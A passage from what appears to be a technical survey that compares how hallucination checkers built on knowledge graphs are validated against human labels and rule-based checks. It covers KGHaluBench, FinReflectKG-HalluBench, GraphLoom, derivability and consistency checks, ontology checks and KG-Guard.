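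FAITH scores the remaining claims by the shortest path between their entities. Its scores for whole answers correlated at 0.696 with ratings by 20 British clinicians, but it was less accurate about individual claims. When clinicians picked the most incorrect claim in an answer, FAITH identified it with an F1 of 0.62. The clinicians' choice was among FAITH's five lowest-scoring claims in 83.6% of cases, which is a weak result if most answers contain only a few claims.

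## KGHaluBench and FinReflectKG-HalluBench: comparing checkers with human labels

Checking whether a checker is right about a particular claim requires human verdicts on the same items, not ratings of whole answers like those the British clinicians gave. Two benchmarks from 2026 provide such verdicts. KGHaluBench covers answers about entities in Wikidata, and FinReflectKG-HalluBench covers answers about company accounts. A third paper, on a system called GraphLoom, also collects human ratings but compares only the overall rates.

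### From three triples to a score

*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests what language models know by asking them about random entries in Wikidata. A program draws an entity, giving priority to less common types such as paintings so that people and businesses don't dominate. It discards relations that make poor questions, such as given names and official websites, and picks three of the remaining triples at random. The language model must then write an overview of about 200 words covering all three relations. In the paper's example, the entity is the actor Robin Williams and the relations are occupation, place of birth and children.

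A small language model first sets aside responses that decline to answer, which earn one point out of three. The entity-level filter then tests whether each remaining response is about the right entity. It compares the response with the entity's Wikipedia description, not with triples:

similarity = 0.7 × closeness in meaning + 0.3 × word overlap

A response below the threshold scores zero. The rest go to the fact-level filter, which looks for each of the three facts in the response. A language model turns each triple into a sentence, such as "Robin Williams was born in Chicago", and up to three models judge it:

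1. An entailment model accepts the fact if the response entails it. This settles 27.58% of facts.
2. Otherwise, Llama 3.1 8B decides whether the response states the fact, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. Only "states" can earn the point. This settles another 71.39%.
3. If Llama finds the fact stated but the entailment model sees a contradiction, Mistral 7B chooses between them. This happens for 1.03% of facts.

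### What the three facts leave out

Unlike ClaimVer, which starts from the claims in a text and looks for triples, KGHaluBench starts from triples and looks for them in the text, so it never checks the response's other claims. Suppose a response says that Robin Williams was an actor, was born in Chicago, had a daughter named Zelda, and won the Academy Award for Best Actor for *Dead Poets Society*. If the three triples are about acting, Chicago and Zelda, the response gets full marks even though the award claim is false. Williams was nominated for that film, but his only Oscar was for a supporting role in *Good Will Hunting*. The entity-level filter would not catch the error either, because the response is clearly about the right person.

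Three facts are a small part of such a response. Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) note in *MiniCheck* that biographies of 110 to 150 words in an earlier test set contain 26 to 41 separate facts.

The method can also penalise a response that contains no errors. If the selected triple names Zelda and the response mentions only Williams's two sons, the missing fact counts as wrong. Robertson and colleagues include such omissions in what they call a hallucination rate. GPT-5, which had the highest overall score of the 25 models, had a rate of 23.87%. This is the share of requested facts that its responses omitted or got wrong, not the share of its claims that were false.

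### Nine students and 900 questions

To validate the filters, nine master's and PhD students answered 900 questions. For 495 questions, they decided whether a response and a Wikipedia description referred to the same entity, ignoring errors of detail. For the other 405, they decided whether a response explicitly stated each of three facts, giving 1,215 verdicts on facts.

The table shows the entity-level filter's results at two thresholds. The last column is calculated from the published percentages, which are consistent with the students judging 205 responses to be about the right entity and 290 to be about the wrong one.

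| Judge | Agreement with students | Precision | Recall | Wrong-entity responses accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, threshold 0.750 | 79.19% | 75.76% | 73.17% | 48 of 290 |
| Filter, threshold 0.700 | 77.98% | 66.44% | 94.63% | 98 of 290 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 73.54% | 82.46% | 45.85% | 20 of 290 |

The paper's headline figure of 79.19% comes from the higher threshold, but Robertson and colleagues prefer the lower one. They argue that a good response rejected at this stage loses all its points, while a bad one that passes will score poorly on the facts. That is reasonable for the total score, but a third of the wrong-entity responses pass at the lower threshold, and the benchmark then records their errors as gaps in detailed knowledge. This makes it harder to distinguish not knowing the entity from not knowing the details, which is the purpose of having two filters. Kappa works out to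 about 0.57 at either threshold and 0.42 for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

The fact-level filter agreed with the students on 87.74% of facts, compared with 79.18% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Part of this gap may arise because the students had to decide whether a response explicitly stated a fact, while GPT-3.5-Turbo was told to also accept facts that were "clearly implied". On the entity questions, it was told to require names to match almost exactly, which may help explain its low recall.

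GPT-3.5-Turbo is also an old baseline. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) tests popular detectors on answers written from retrieved text and finds that an ordinary language model used as a judge performs competitively.

The paper doesn't report how often the students agreed with each other. Both 495 and 405 divide evenly by nine, so each question may have gone to only one student, leaving no agreement to measure. The filter and the students differ on 12% of fact verdicts, and some of those differences may therefore be the students' mistakes.

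If they are all the filter's mistakes, they greatly affect the published rates. Suppose the filter wrongly rejects 12.26% of the facts that a response states and wrongly accepts 12.26% of those it doesn't. GPT-5's true rate would then be about 15%, not the published 23.87%. The real correction could be larger or smaller, because the paper doesn't report the two kinds of error separately.

### Financial answers and the triples behind them

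KGHaluBench treats Wikidata's facts as correct. Many facts may be wrong in a graph that software has extracted from documents. In *FinReflectKG*, Kumar, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) test how such a graph affects checkers. Their benchmark, FinReflectKG-HalluBench, uses the annual reports that large American companies file with the financial regulator.

The language model Qwen-3-235B extracted triples from the reports. It then wrote questions and answers for one page at a time, given the page and five to seven of its triples, and cited a triple and some lines of the page for each answer. Kumar and colleagues didn't check the triples by hand and applied their automatic corrections loosely, so the graph contains the kinds of errors that extraction normally produces.

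Nine of the company's AI researchers and engineers, who had some experience of finance, labelled the answers. Each answer had one annotator, who saw the page, the triples, the question, the answer and Qwen's reasoning. Annotators labelled an answer "grounded" only if it was correct according to the page, and both the cited triple and the cited lines supported it. They labelled 513 of the 755 answers grounded and 242 hallucinated.

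The second label covers several faults. Suppose a page gives a company's 2024 capital spending as $0.7 billion and the answer says the same, but the cited triple gives the year as 2023. The page supports the answer, yet the label is "hallucinated" because the triple is wrong. An answer that omits the word "billion" gets the same label. The benchmark therefore doesn't distinguish between contradicted claims, unsupported claims and correct claims with a bad citation.

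Each detector judged all 755 answers twice, once with the page alone and once with the triples added. The table gives each detector's F1 for "grounded" and its Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely its labels match the human labels. An MCC of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Detector | F1, page only | F1, with triples | MCC, page only | MCC, with triples |
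|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-235B as judge | 0.863 | 0.818 | 0.505 | 0.205 |
| GPT-OSS-120B as judge | 0.849 | 0.806 | 0.493 | 0.159 |
| Lynx-8B, a fine-tuned judge | 0.831 | 0.809 | 0.374 | 0.185 |
| Vectara, a trained classifier | 0.848 | 0.810 | 0.435 | 0.242 |
| LettuceDetect, which marks faulty words | 0.827 | 0.809 | 0.343 | 0.054 |
| DeBERTa-v3, an entailment model | 0.809 | 0.808 | 0.177 | 0.117 |
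| Qwen embeddings | 0.824 | 0.824 | 0.317 | 0.288 |
| Stella embeddings | 0.820 | 0.809 | 0.304 | 0.264 |

The F1 scores make the detectors look better than they are, because a program that always answered "grounded" would score 0.809. With the triples added, six of the eight detectors are within 0.003 of that. The decline is clearer in MCC, which fell by 59% for the Qwen judge and 84% for LettuceDetect. The triples corrected 20 of the Qwen judge's verdicts but made 93 others wrong, a net loss of almost 10 points of accuracy.

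Kumar and colleagues inspected errors and concluded that language models rely too heavily on structured data, even when it contradicts the page. The most common fault they found in the triples was a wrong date or period, followed by invented entities, wrong numbers and facts from a different context.

Much of the effect may arise because Qwen wrote each answer from the triples that the detectors later saw as evidence. If a page gives a figure for 2023 but the triple has the year wrong as 2024, an answer based on the triple will have the wrong year too. A judge with only the page can notice the mismatch, but adding the triple gives the error apparent support. The entailment model's results fit this explanation, since it flagged 13 of the 242 hallucinated answers when it saw no triples and only 4 when it did.

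The embedding methods' results changed least, but this may not mean they check answers well. They score how similar in meaning the answer is to each line of evidence and keep the highest score, so a few extra lines often make no difference. Even without triples, they were much less accurate than the large judges.

The experiment has no condition in which all the triples are correct, so it can't separate the effect of wrong triples from the effect of adding any triples. Kumar and colleagues do report individual cases in which accurate triples helped. The scores are also slightly inflated, because each detector's threshold was the one that worked best on the same 755 answers used to score it.

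Qwen extracted the triples, wrote the answers, helped select the pages and then served as a judge. Its judgments might have been biased towards its own work, but comparing them with the human labels would have revealed this. GPT-OSS-120B also scored almost as well with only the page.

### Circular evaluation and GraphLoom

Without human labels, overlap between a system and its scorer can make the system look much better than it is. Suppose a system writes 100 claims, 20 of them unsupported, and its verifier catches 12 of the 20, which the system then corrects. If the same verifier scores the result, it finds no errors, although 8 remain. This is circular evaluation. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), which describes an automatic way to score reports, warns that a writer and a scorer may unintentionally share an underlying model or a similar prompt.

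In *GraphLoom*, Ali, Malik and colleagues (2026) try to avoid the problem with a system that answers questions about images, text and tables. One model describes the image, another program extracts triples from the description, and the system adds triples from two public collections. A language model drafts an answer using selected triples as evidence. DeBERTa-v3 then checks each claim in the draft, and the language model rewrites the parts that lack support.

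For the final score, Ali and colleagues use a different checker, MiniCheck, on 1,500 examples. It labelled 10.5% of GraphLoom's claims unsupported. In a separate comparison on one of the three test sets, the rate was 13.9% without the rewriting step and 10.5% with it. Because DeBERTa-v3 guided the rewriting, a drop measured by MiniCheck is better evidence of improvement than one measured by DeBERTa-v3 would be.

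The two checkers may still share weaknesses. Tang and colleagues released three versions of MiniCheck, one built on DeBERTa-v3, and Ali and colleagues don't say which they used.

Both checkers also rely on much the same evidence. If the vision model mistakes a cushion for a cat, the description and the triples will mention a cat, and both checkers can accept an answer about the cat. As in the financial benchmark, the error and its apparent support have the same source. A second checker can't solve this without new evidence. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) likewise finds that a language model judge misses faults when it doesn't have the evidence for them, and recommends verifying repairs with a tool outside the loop.

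### What the human ratings of GraphLoom add

Three language-technology researchers independently assessed 300 outputs, 100 from each test set, and a majority vote decided each case. They judged 68.5% of GraphLoom's outputs free of unsupported claims, compared with 61.0% for a simpler version that received its evidence as plain text and 39.5% for LLaVA-1.5, an older vision model. The researchers and MiniCheck ranked all eight systems in the same order.

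MiniCheck's 10.5% is compatible with people rejecting 31.5% of outputs, because the first figure is a share of claims and the second is a share of whole outputs. If each output contained three claims, each with an independent 10.5% chance of being unsupported, about 28% of outputs would contain at least one unsupported claim.

The human ratings support the ranking without relying on either checker, and people can consider the image. But the rubric accepts a visual claim if either the image or the retrieved evidence clearly supports it, so the imaginary cat could still pass. The sample is also small. Even with 300 outputs for each system, chance alone could move a rate of 68.5% by about five points.

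The ratings don't validate MiniCheck's individual verdicts, because people judged whole outputs and MiniCheck judged claims. Ali and colleagues don't report how often MiniCheck found a fault in the outputs that people rejected, which they could have measured by running it on the same 300 outputs. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of another field that uses automatic judges, recommends reporting agreement, the errors caught and the good items passed, instead of only an overall correlation.

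*Beyond Correctness* (2025) comes closer to this standard. It uses a reward model to train a language model to reason faithfully, and compares the reward model's labels with human labels on 100 samples. The labels agree on 91% of them, with a kappa of 0.82. A separate model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, produces the final scores. It is not fully independent of the reward model, however, because the reward model learned from labels by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which belongs to the same family.

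### MiniCheck on triples

GraphLoom's score also raises the question of whether MiniCheck works on triples at all. Tang and colleagues designed it to compare sentences with prose documents. For part of its training data, GPT-4 wrote documents in which a reader must combine two sentences to establish each fact. Removing one of those sentences produced a document that no longer supports the claim. These examples teach the model to check every part of a claim, which would also help with triples.

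On ten sets of human-labelled claims, the best version of MiniCheck had an average balanced accuracy of 74.7%, close to GPT-4's 75.3%, at less than a four-hundredth of the cost. But the evidence in those sets was prose. Ali and colleagues turn their triples into a list of short sentences without dates or conditions, which differs considerably from a news article, and they don't test MiniCheck's accuracy on such text.

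MiniCheck also gives only two verdicts, supported and unsupported, and counts contradicted claims as unsupported. GraphLoom's 10.5% therefore includes both claims that the evidence contradicts and claims that it doesn't mention.

*PEARL* (2026) uses MiniCheck in the opposite direction, to test whether sentences in a scientific paper support the claims in a graph extracted from it. This is closer to the task MiniCheck was trained on. Even so, *PEARL* uses the result to help decide which source links need a manual check, and has a separate, stricter rule for accepting a graph.

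### Who labelled, and where the errors came from

| | KGHaluBench | FinReflectKG-HalluBench | GraphLoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | Nine master's and PhD students | Nine AI researchers and engineers | Three language-technology researchers |
| People per item | Not stated, possibly one | One | Three |
| Items | 495 entity matches and 1,215 facts | 755 answers | 300 outputs |
| Evidence they saw | Wikipedia description or three graph facts | Page, triples and the model's reasoning | Visual and retrieved evidence |
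| Agreement between annotators | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Compared with the checker item by item | Yes | Yes | No |
| Source of errors | Models' own answers | Models' own answers and extracted triples | Models' own answers |

GraphLoom has the best labelling method, because it uses three annotators and two can outvote a third who makes a mistake. The other two have a better comparison between the checker and the human labels. In FinReflectKG-HalluBench, the annotators also saw Qwen's explanation of why its answer was right, which may have made them more willing to accept the answer. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* reports that label errors make detectors perform worse, so a low score against a single annotator's labels may partly reflect errors in those labels.

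The evidence shown to annotators also limits which errors their labels can capture. The students in the KGHaluBench study saw only three facts, so they could not object to a false claim that those facts didn't cover. FinReflectKG-HalluBench's annotators saw the page and could reject an answer that matched a triple if the triple itself was wrong.

Unlike CAQA, which edits triples, none of the three designs plants errors in correct text. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of hallucination benchmarks, calls errors natural if a model makes them while doing the intended task, semi-natural if researchers choose conditions that make errors likelier, and synthetic if researchers create them directly. The financial benchmark is closest to semi-natural, because Kumar and colleagues kept only pages on which Qwen had flagged at least one question or answer as poor. Its 32% share of hallucinated answers therefore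 doesn't show how often such a system normally hallucinates.

The length of an answer can indicate whether it contains a planted error. *Beyond Binary Detection* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) examined 15,443 pairs of answers in PHANTOM, a financial benchmark for which a language model deliberately wrote both a faithful and a hallucinated answer to each question. The hallucinated answers averaged 76.5 words and the faithful ones 35.0. About three quarters of the hallucinated answers have at least 55 words, and about three quarters of the faithful ones have at most 55, so a program that flagged every answer longer than 55 words would be right about 75% of the time without reading the source.

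Training on planted errors can still produce a useful checker. MiniCheck was trained partly on documents with sentences deliberately removed, yet it came close to GPT-4 at detecting errors that models had made on their own. *HalluPeer* (2026) trained a detector on errors planted in reviews of scientific papers, then tested it on 1,161 real reviews in which people had found 20 errors. The detector caught all 20, but its false positive rate was 22.1%. If that rate is per review, the detector raised about 250 false alarms.

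## Rule-based checks: what they can and cannot catch

Most of the checkers described so far use a language model or another trained model to decide whether a claim is supported. Fixed rules can do part of this work instead. They give the same verdict every time, and a reader can trace each verdict to a rule and the triples it used. But rules miss many of the errors that models actually make, and tests with planted errors can hide this.

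### Adding up matches

One simple rule is to count how much of an answer matches the graph. Jia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Enhanced Heterogeneous Graph RAG for Academic Question Answering*, use this rule in a system that answers questions about academic papers, their authors and the journals or conferences that published them. A language model drafts an answer from the retrieved subgraph. The system then extracts the answer's entities, relations and attributes and calculates a consistency score:

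score = β₁ × entity match + β₂ × relation match + β₃ × attribute match

Entity match is the share of names in the answer that link to entries in the subgraph. Relation match measures whether the subgraph contains the relations in the answer, and attribute match measures whether details such as years and citation counts agree. If the score is below a threshold, the system rewrites the answer, at most twice, or reports uncertainty.

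Jia and colleagues don't state the weights or the threshold. Suppose the weights are equal and an answer says that Ana Silva wrote a certain paper, published in 2021. The subgraph contains both Silva and the paper, and the year is right, but someone else wrote the paper. The entities and the attribute match fully and the relation not at all, so the score is (1 + 0 + 1) / 3, or two thirds. The answer passes at any threshold up to that value, even though its main statement is false.

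An answer that names the right author but gives a year missing from the graph would also score two thirds, so no threshold can separate it from the false one. A false relation lowers the score even less in a longer answer. If one of ten relations is false and everything else matches, the score is (1 + 0.9 + 1) / 3, or 0.97. ClaimVer's score has the same weakness.

Jia and colleagues tested the verification step only by its effect on the final answers. They generated 400 questions from each of two academic graphs, and the full system correctly answered 76.7% and 73.4%, respectively. They report that verification improved the answers' F1, but they didn't compare its results with human judgments, so its rates of missed errors and false alarms are unknown.

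### Whether an answer follows and whether the facts conflict

*Less but Sufficient* (Jwa, Oh and colleagues, 2026) uses logical rules instead of a sum. Its derivability check tests whether an answer follows from the retrieved triples, and its consistency check tests whether the triples conflict with each other.

Their main example comes from CLUTRR, a set of computer-generated family stories. In a version with names added, the question is how Tom is related to Sam. The evidence has two triples: (Sam, sister, Maya), meaning that Maya is Sam's sister, and (Maya, father, Tom). One of the rules is that the father of a person's sibling is also that person's father. The table shows what happens when the evidence changes:

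| Evidence | Derivability check | Consistency check |
|---|---|---|
| Both triples | Passes: Tom is Sam's father | Passes |
| Only (Sam, sister, Maya) | Fails: nothing connects Sam to Tom | Passes |
| Both triples and the false triple (Maya, parent, Sam) | Passes: the answer still follows | Fails: Sam can't be both Maya's sibling and her parent |

The last row shows why both checks are necessary. When Jwa and colleagues added a false triple of this kind to the evidence for 4,361 questions, 99.9% of the altered evidence sets still passed the derivability check.

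A check can give the wrong verdict if its rules don't always hold. For example, if Sam and Maya are half-siblings with the same mother, Tom may not be Sam's father. CLUTRR's correct answers come from the same rules that the checks use, so the 99.2% accuracy of the derived answers shows only that they agree with those rules, which may not hold for real families. On a subset of the questions, GPT-5 with reasoning was right 44.7% of the time when it could also reply that the facts were insufficient or contradictory, and 89.0% of the time after Jwa and colleagues added the rules to its prompt.

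These checks apply to short answers and the triples behind them, but parts of the method should also work for claims in prose. Once a checker has converted a claim into a triple, a derivability check could test whether the retrieved triples establish it. If they do, the claim is supported. If they don't, a consistency check could add the claim's triple to the evidence and look for a conflict. The claim is contradicted if there is a conflict and unsupported otherwise. This should prevent verdicts like ClaimVer's on Airbus, but it would not fix errors in splitting or entity linking. Jwa and colleagues assume that the system already knows which entities a question is about.

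### Learning the rules from similar questions

Most graphs don't come with rules like CLUTRR's. For two sets of questions about Freebase, WebQSP and ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ), Jwa and colleagues instead predict a query using training questions whose correct queries are known. WebQSP contains questions from web searches, and CWQ extends them with extra steps and conditions.

For the question "who did vladimir lenin marry?", the system finds the ten most similar training questions. Each vote, weighted by similarity, goes to that question's own chain of relations. Freebase stores a marriage as a separate record, so the winning chain goes from a person to a marriage record and then to the spouse. It leads to Nadezhda Krupskaya and gets 89% of the vote, above the 60% required on WebQSP. The check also fails if the votes include a condition that the graph can't test, such as a date.

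Jwa and colleagues fixed their method and hypotheses in a written plan, then tested this on questions they had set aside. The table shows how often the derived answer exactly matched the benchmark's answer. The counts in the "an answer follows" rows are calculated from the published percentages.

| Test set | Requirement | Questions answered | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
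| WebQSP (500 questions) | An answer follows | 44.4% | 181 | 41 | 81.5% |
| WebQSP | Exactly one answer follows | 17.6% | 79 | 9 | 89.8% |
| CWQ (1,501 questions) | An answer follows | 9.7% | 90 | 55 | 62.1% |
| CWQ | Exactly one answer follows | 4.9% | 70 | 3 | 95.9% |

Requiring a single answer works much better on CWQ than on WebQSP. On CWQ it removes 52 of the 55 wrong answers and 20 right ones. On WebQSP it removes 32 wrong answers but also 102 right ones, many of them probably for questions with several correct answers. The high percentages come from small samples, with 95% intervals of 82% to 95% for WebQSP and 87% to 100% for CWQ.

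The requirement seems to select easy questions. On the main WebQSP test set, the derived answers that met it were right 91.3% of the time. GPT-5 with reasoning got 90.6% of those same questions right from the same evidence, compared with 64.4% of all WebQSP questions. On these questions, the method's advantage is that it needs no language model to write the answer and shows exactly how it reached the answer.

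### When a query runs but misreads the question

A query can run without errors and return true facts but still answer the wrong question. *What Does an Ontology Catch?* (Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek, 2026) gives the example of a model that is asked who founded Dublin and writes a query for people born there. The query returns real people who were born in Dublin, so nothing in the result reveals the mistake.

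The derivability check has the same limitation, because it tests whether the predicted query leads to an answer, not whether it means the same as the question. On the main WebQSP test set, 743 questions passed the check, but the predicted query matched a correct one for only 79.3% of them. Of the 158 wrong answers that passed, 55 came from a chain of relations that the benchmark doesn't list for the question. Another 69 included all the right answers plus extra ones, nearly always because the query left out a condition.

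For the WebQSP question "Who is the president of Peru now?", a query that ignores "now" would also return past presidents. The version of Freebase that Jwa and colleagues used contains no dates, so the check can't find the current president even if the query includes the condition. A missing condition tends to produce too many answers, which helps explain why requiring a single answer works so well on CWQ. On the main CWQ test set, 3.6% of the passing single answers were wrong, compared with 86.5% of passing results with two or more answers.

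The benchmark's answers may also be wrong. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, inspected samples by hand and judged only 52% of WebQSP's examples and 49.3% of CWQ's to be factually correct. WebQSP lists Ollanta Humala, whose term ended in 2016, as an answer to the Peru question, and gives "2005" as the answer to a question about where Andy Murray started playing tennis.

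The questions that pass the check may have better labels than average, so this doesn't mean that half of the answers in the table above are false. But "right" in the table only means that an answer matches the benchmark. This favors the derived answers, which come from the same graph as the benchmark's answers, through similar queries, and can repeat the same mistakes.

### Checking queries against a schema

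Many graphs have an ontology, a formal description of the kinds of entities they contain and how relations connect them. Under an ontology in which only people have birth dates and no city is a person, a program can reject a query for Dublin's birth date. A query for people born in Dublin passes because all its types match the ontology.

Orzechowski and colleagues tested such checks on UniProt, a graph about proteins. Seven models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, answered 210 questions three times each. The researchers also planted faults in correct queries, for example by swapping one relation for another, and counted those that changed the answer. They compared UniProt's published ontology, one derived automatically from its data, and a simple rule that flags any query with an empty result:

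| Check | Planted faults caught | Real wrong answers caught | Real correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty result | 79.2% | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| Published ontology | 60.1% | 18.9% | 16.8% |
| Ontology derived from the data | 75.6% | 8.2% | 3.5% |

All three checks perform much better on the planted faults than on real errors. Most of the planted faults produce an empty result, which is easy to notice, whereas almost all of the models' wrong answers came with plausible results.

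The published ontology flags correct answers at almost the same rate as wrong ones. If a quarter of 1,000 answers were wrong, it would flag about 47 of the 250 wrong answers and 126 of the 750 correct ones. Only 27% of its flags would be on wrong answers, compared with 25% for flags placed at random.

Two annotators examined 32 of its false alarms. They agreed that 17 came from queries using a term that the ontology doesn't declare, and 11 from reading the ontology under the closed-world assumption, so that a missing type counted as a violation. The ontology and the data also contradict each other in places. For example, the ontology defines one property as a decimal number, but all 139 of its values are whole numbers.

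Checks against the ontologies in the table caught none of 245 planted changes of meaning, such as asking for the largest value instead of the smallest. A language model that was also given the question caught all 41 of those it judged. But acting on its flags made the answers worse overall, because when the models retried after a flag, they spoiled more correct answers than they fixed wrong ones.

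### Contradictions that need a second path

The consistency check of Jwa and colleagues also does far better on planted errors than on natural ones. Where a graph has no rules, a program learns which relations normally occur together by following random paths through the graph and counting which relations connect the two ends. If one person is another's sister, the graph almost never also lists them as father and child, so a triple that does is suspicious. The check also flags two different values for a single-valued relation.

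This learned check caught between 83% and 100% of the contradictions that Jwa and colleagues planted, depending on the type and the dataset. But it can judge a triple by its surroundings only when the evidence contains a second path, meaning other triples that connect the same two entities. In the family example, the true triple that Maya is Sam's sister provides that path for the false triple that Sam is Maya's parent. Most of the planted contradictions had a second path because of how the researchers constructed them.

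Ordinary evidence rarely has a second path. In the evidence selected for WebQSP and CWQ questions, only 2.5% of 17,881 mentions of facts between named entities had one. For the question about Lenin's marriage, the evidence is a single chain from Lenin through a marriage record to Krupskaya. If the record named the wrong woman, nothing in the chain would contradict it. The rule about single-valued relations covers another 2.2% of mentions, and it found no conflicts among them.

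When a second path does exist, the check often raises a false alarm. Jwa and colleagues set its threshold to flag about 1% of consistent evidence sets. Of the 1,369 such sets for WebQSP, only 37 contained a second path, and the check flagged 10 of those and none of the others. The false alarm rate is therefore 0.7% overall, but 27% among the sets that the check could test this way.

Retrieving more triples creates more second paths but doesn't solve the problem. Another retrieval method supplies 100 triples per WebQSP question, and 92.7% of these larger sets contain at least one second path. But when Jwa and colleagues planted a reversed fact in 165 of the sets, the check flagged only 1.2% of them, the same share as before. Larger sets contain more combinations of relations that are unusual but true, so a false triple stands out less.

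The test on natural errors shows that the check has difficulties beyond a lack of second paths. Jwa and colleagues compared 25 errors already present in Freebase with 905 facts that other evidence supported, and gave the check up to 20 triples around each one. About 95% of each group had a second path. The check flagged every error it could judge, but also 99.4% of the correct facts it could judge.

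Its AUC was 0.52. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen correct fact, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The planted errors included relations that can't both be true, such as being someone's sibling and parent. Many natural errors are probably more ordinary, such as a wrong but possible spouse, and fit the usual patterns as well as correct facts do.

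The natural-error test included only 25 errors, and language models identified them by comparing Freebase with Wikidata, so some labels may be wrong. When GPT-5 judged the same facts independently, it agreed with 85.3% of the labels and found more errors, but the AUC was still only 0.53.

### Wrong facts already in the graph

The checks are even less likely to catch an error that is already in the graph when the system selects its evidence. Suppose the graph lists Bob instead of Tom as Maya's father. The system retrieves (Sam, sister, Maya) and (Maya, father, Bob), and the rules correctly derive from these triples that Bob is Sam's father. The derivability check passes because an answer follows, and the consistency check passes because the graph lacks the true triple that would conflict with the false one.

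Jwa and colleagues tested this by replacing one fact needed to answer a question with a false one in the graph. On WebQSP, 43.1% of the altered questions got a wrong answer that neither check detected, compared with 97.9% on CLUTRR. The checks did not catch all the remaining WebQSP cases, since some questions had no derived answer or still got the right one. The consistency check flagged only 2 of the 1,132 WebQSP cases.

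When they instead left the true fact in place and added a second, false value for a single-valued relation, the check caught 96.4% of the errors, because it had two values to compare. This suggests comparing the graph with another source, such as a second graph or the document a triple came from. Without one, a checker can establish only that an answer follows from the graph. Jwa and colleagues recommend telling users that a passing answer was derived under the predicted relations and that the check found no conflict of the kinds it covers, instead of calling the answer verified.

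### KG-Guard: learning to spot wrong answers

A detector can learn from examples of right and wrong answers instead of applying rules. KG-Guard, the graph network that Sawczyn and colleagues trained, takes a question, its retrieved subgraph, the entities named in the question and a language model's proposed answers. It marks those entities and answers, adds the question to the graph as an extra node, and estimates the probability that each answer is wrong.

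KG-Guard takes the question as input, so it could in principle detect that people born in Dublin don't answer a question about who founded the city. The consistency check can't do this because it uses only the triples.

KG-Guard's training labels come from the benchmarks' lists of correct answers, and any answer not on the list counts as wrong. If retrieval missed all the listed answers, everything the language model proposes is labelled wrong, so KG-Guard may partly be learning to recognise failed retrieval. The labels also record whether an answer is correct rather than whether the triples support it, so a right answer that the model guessed from memory counts as correct. If the list is incomplete, a true answer missing from it counts as wrong.

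The table compares KG-Guard's F1 for detecting wrong answers with the F1 of two simpler methods, one that flags every answer and a version of the detector without the graph.

| Test set | KG-Guard | Flag every answer | Question text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | 82.0 | 65.9 | 70.8 |
| CWQ | 87.4 | 83.5 | 83.0 |
| PUGG (Polish) | 84.3 | 83.5 | 81.7 |

KG-Guard's advantage is clear on WebQSP but small on the other two sets. More than 71% of the proposed answers in those sets are wrong, so flagging everything already gives a high F1. The difference in accuracy is larger. On PUGG, KG-Guard judges 78.8% of answers correctly, compared with 71.6% for flagging everything.

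False alarms are a bigger concern. Judging from the published figures, KG-Guard flags about one in eight correct answers on WebQSP, a third on CWQ and six in ten on PUGG. Raising its threshold would reduce these false alarms but miss more wrong answers. GPT-5-mini makes the opposite trade-off on PUGG, where 96.3% of its flags are right but it misses more than a quarter of the wrong answers.

The better detector also depends on the system that produced the answers. Sawczyn and colleagues repeated the test with answers from G-Retriever, which uses a language model fine-tuned for the task. GPT-5-mini then had the higher F1 on all three sets, with 85.9, 88.4 and 90.5, compared with 77.4, 86.4 and 86.9 for KG-Guard. KG-Guard is much cheaper to run, but Sawczyn and colleagues trained a new version for each combination of answering model and retrieval method. It also gives only a probability for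 each answer, so a reader who doubts a flag has no rule or chain of triples to inspect.
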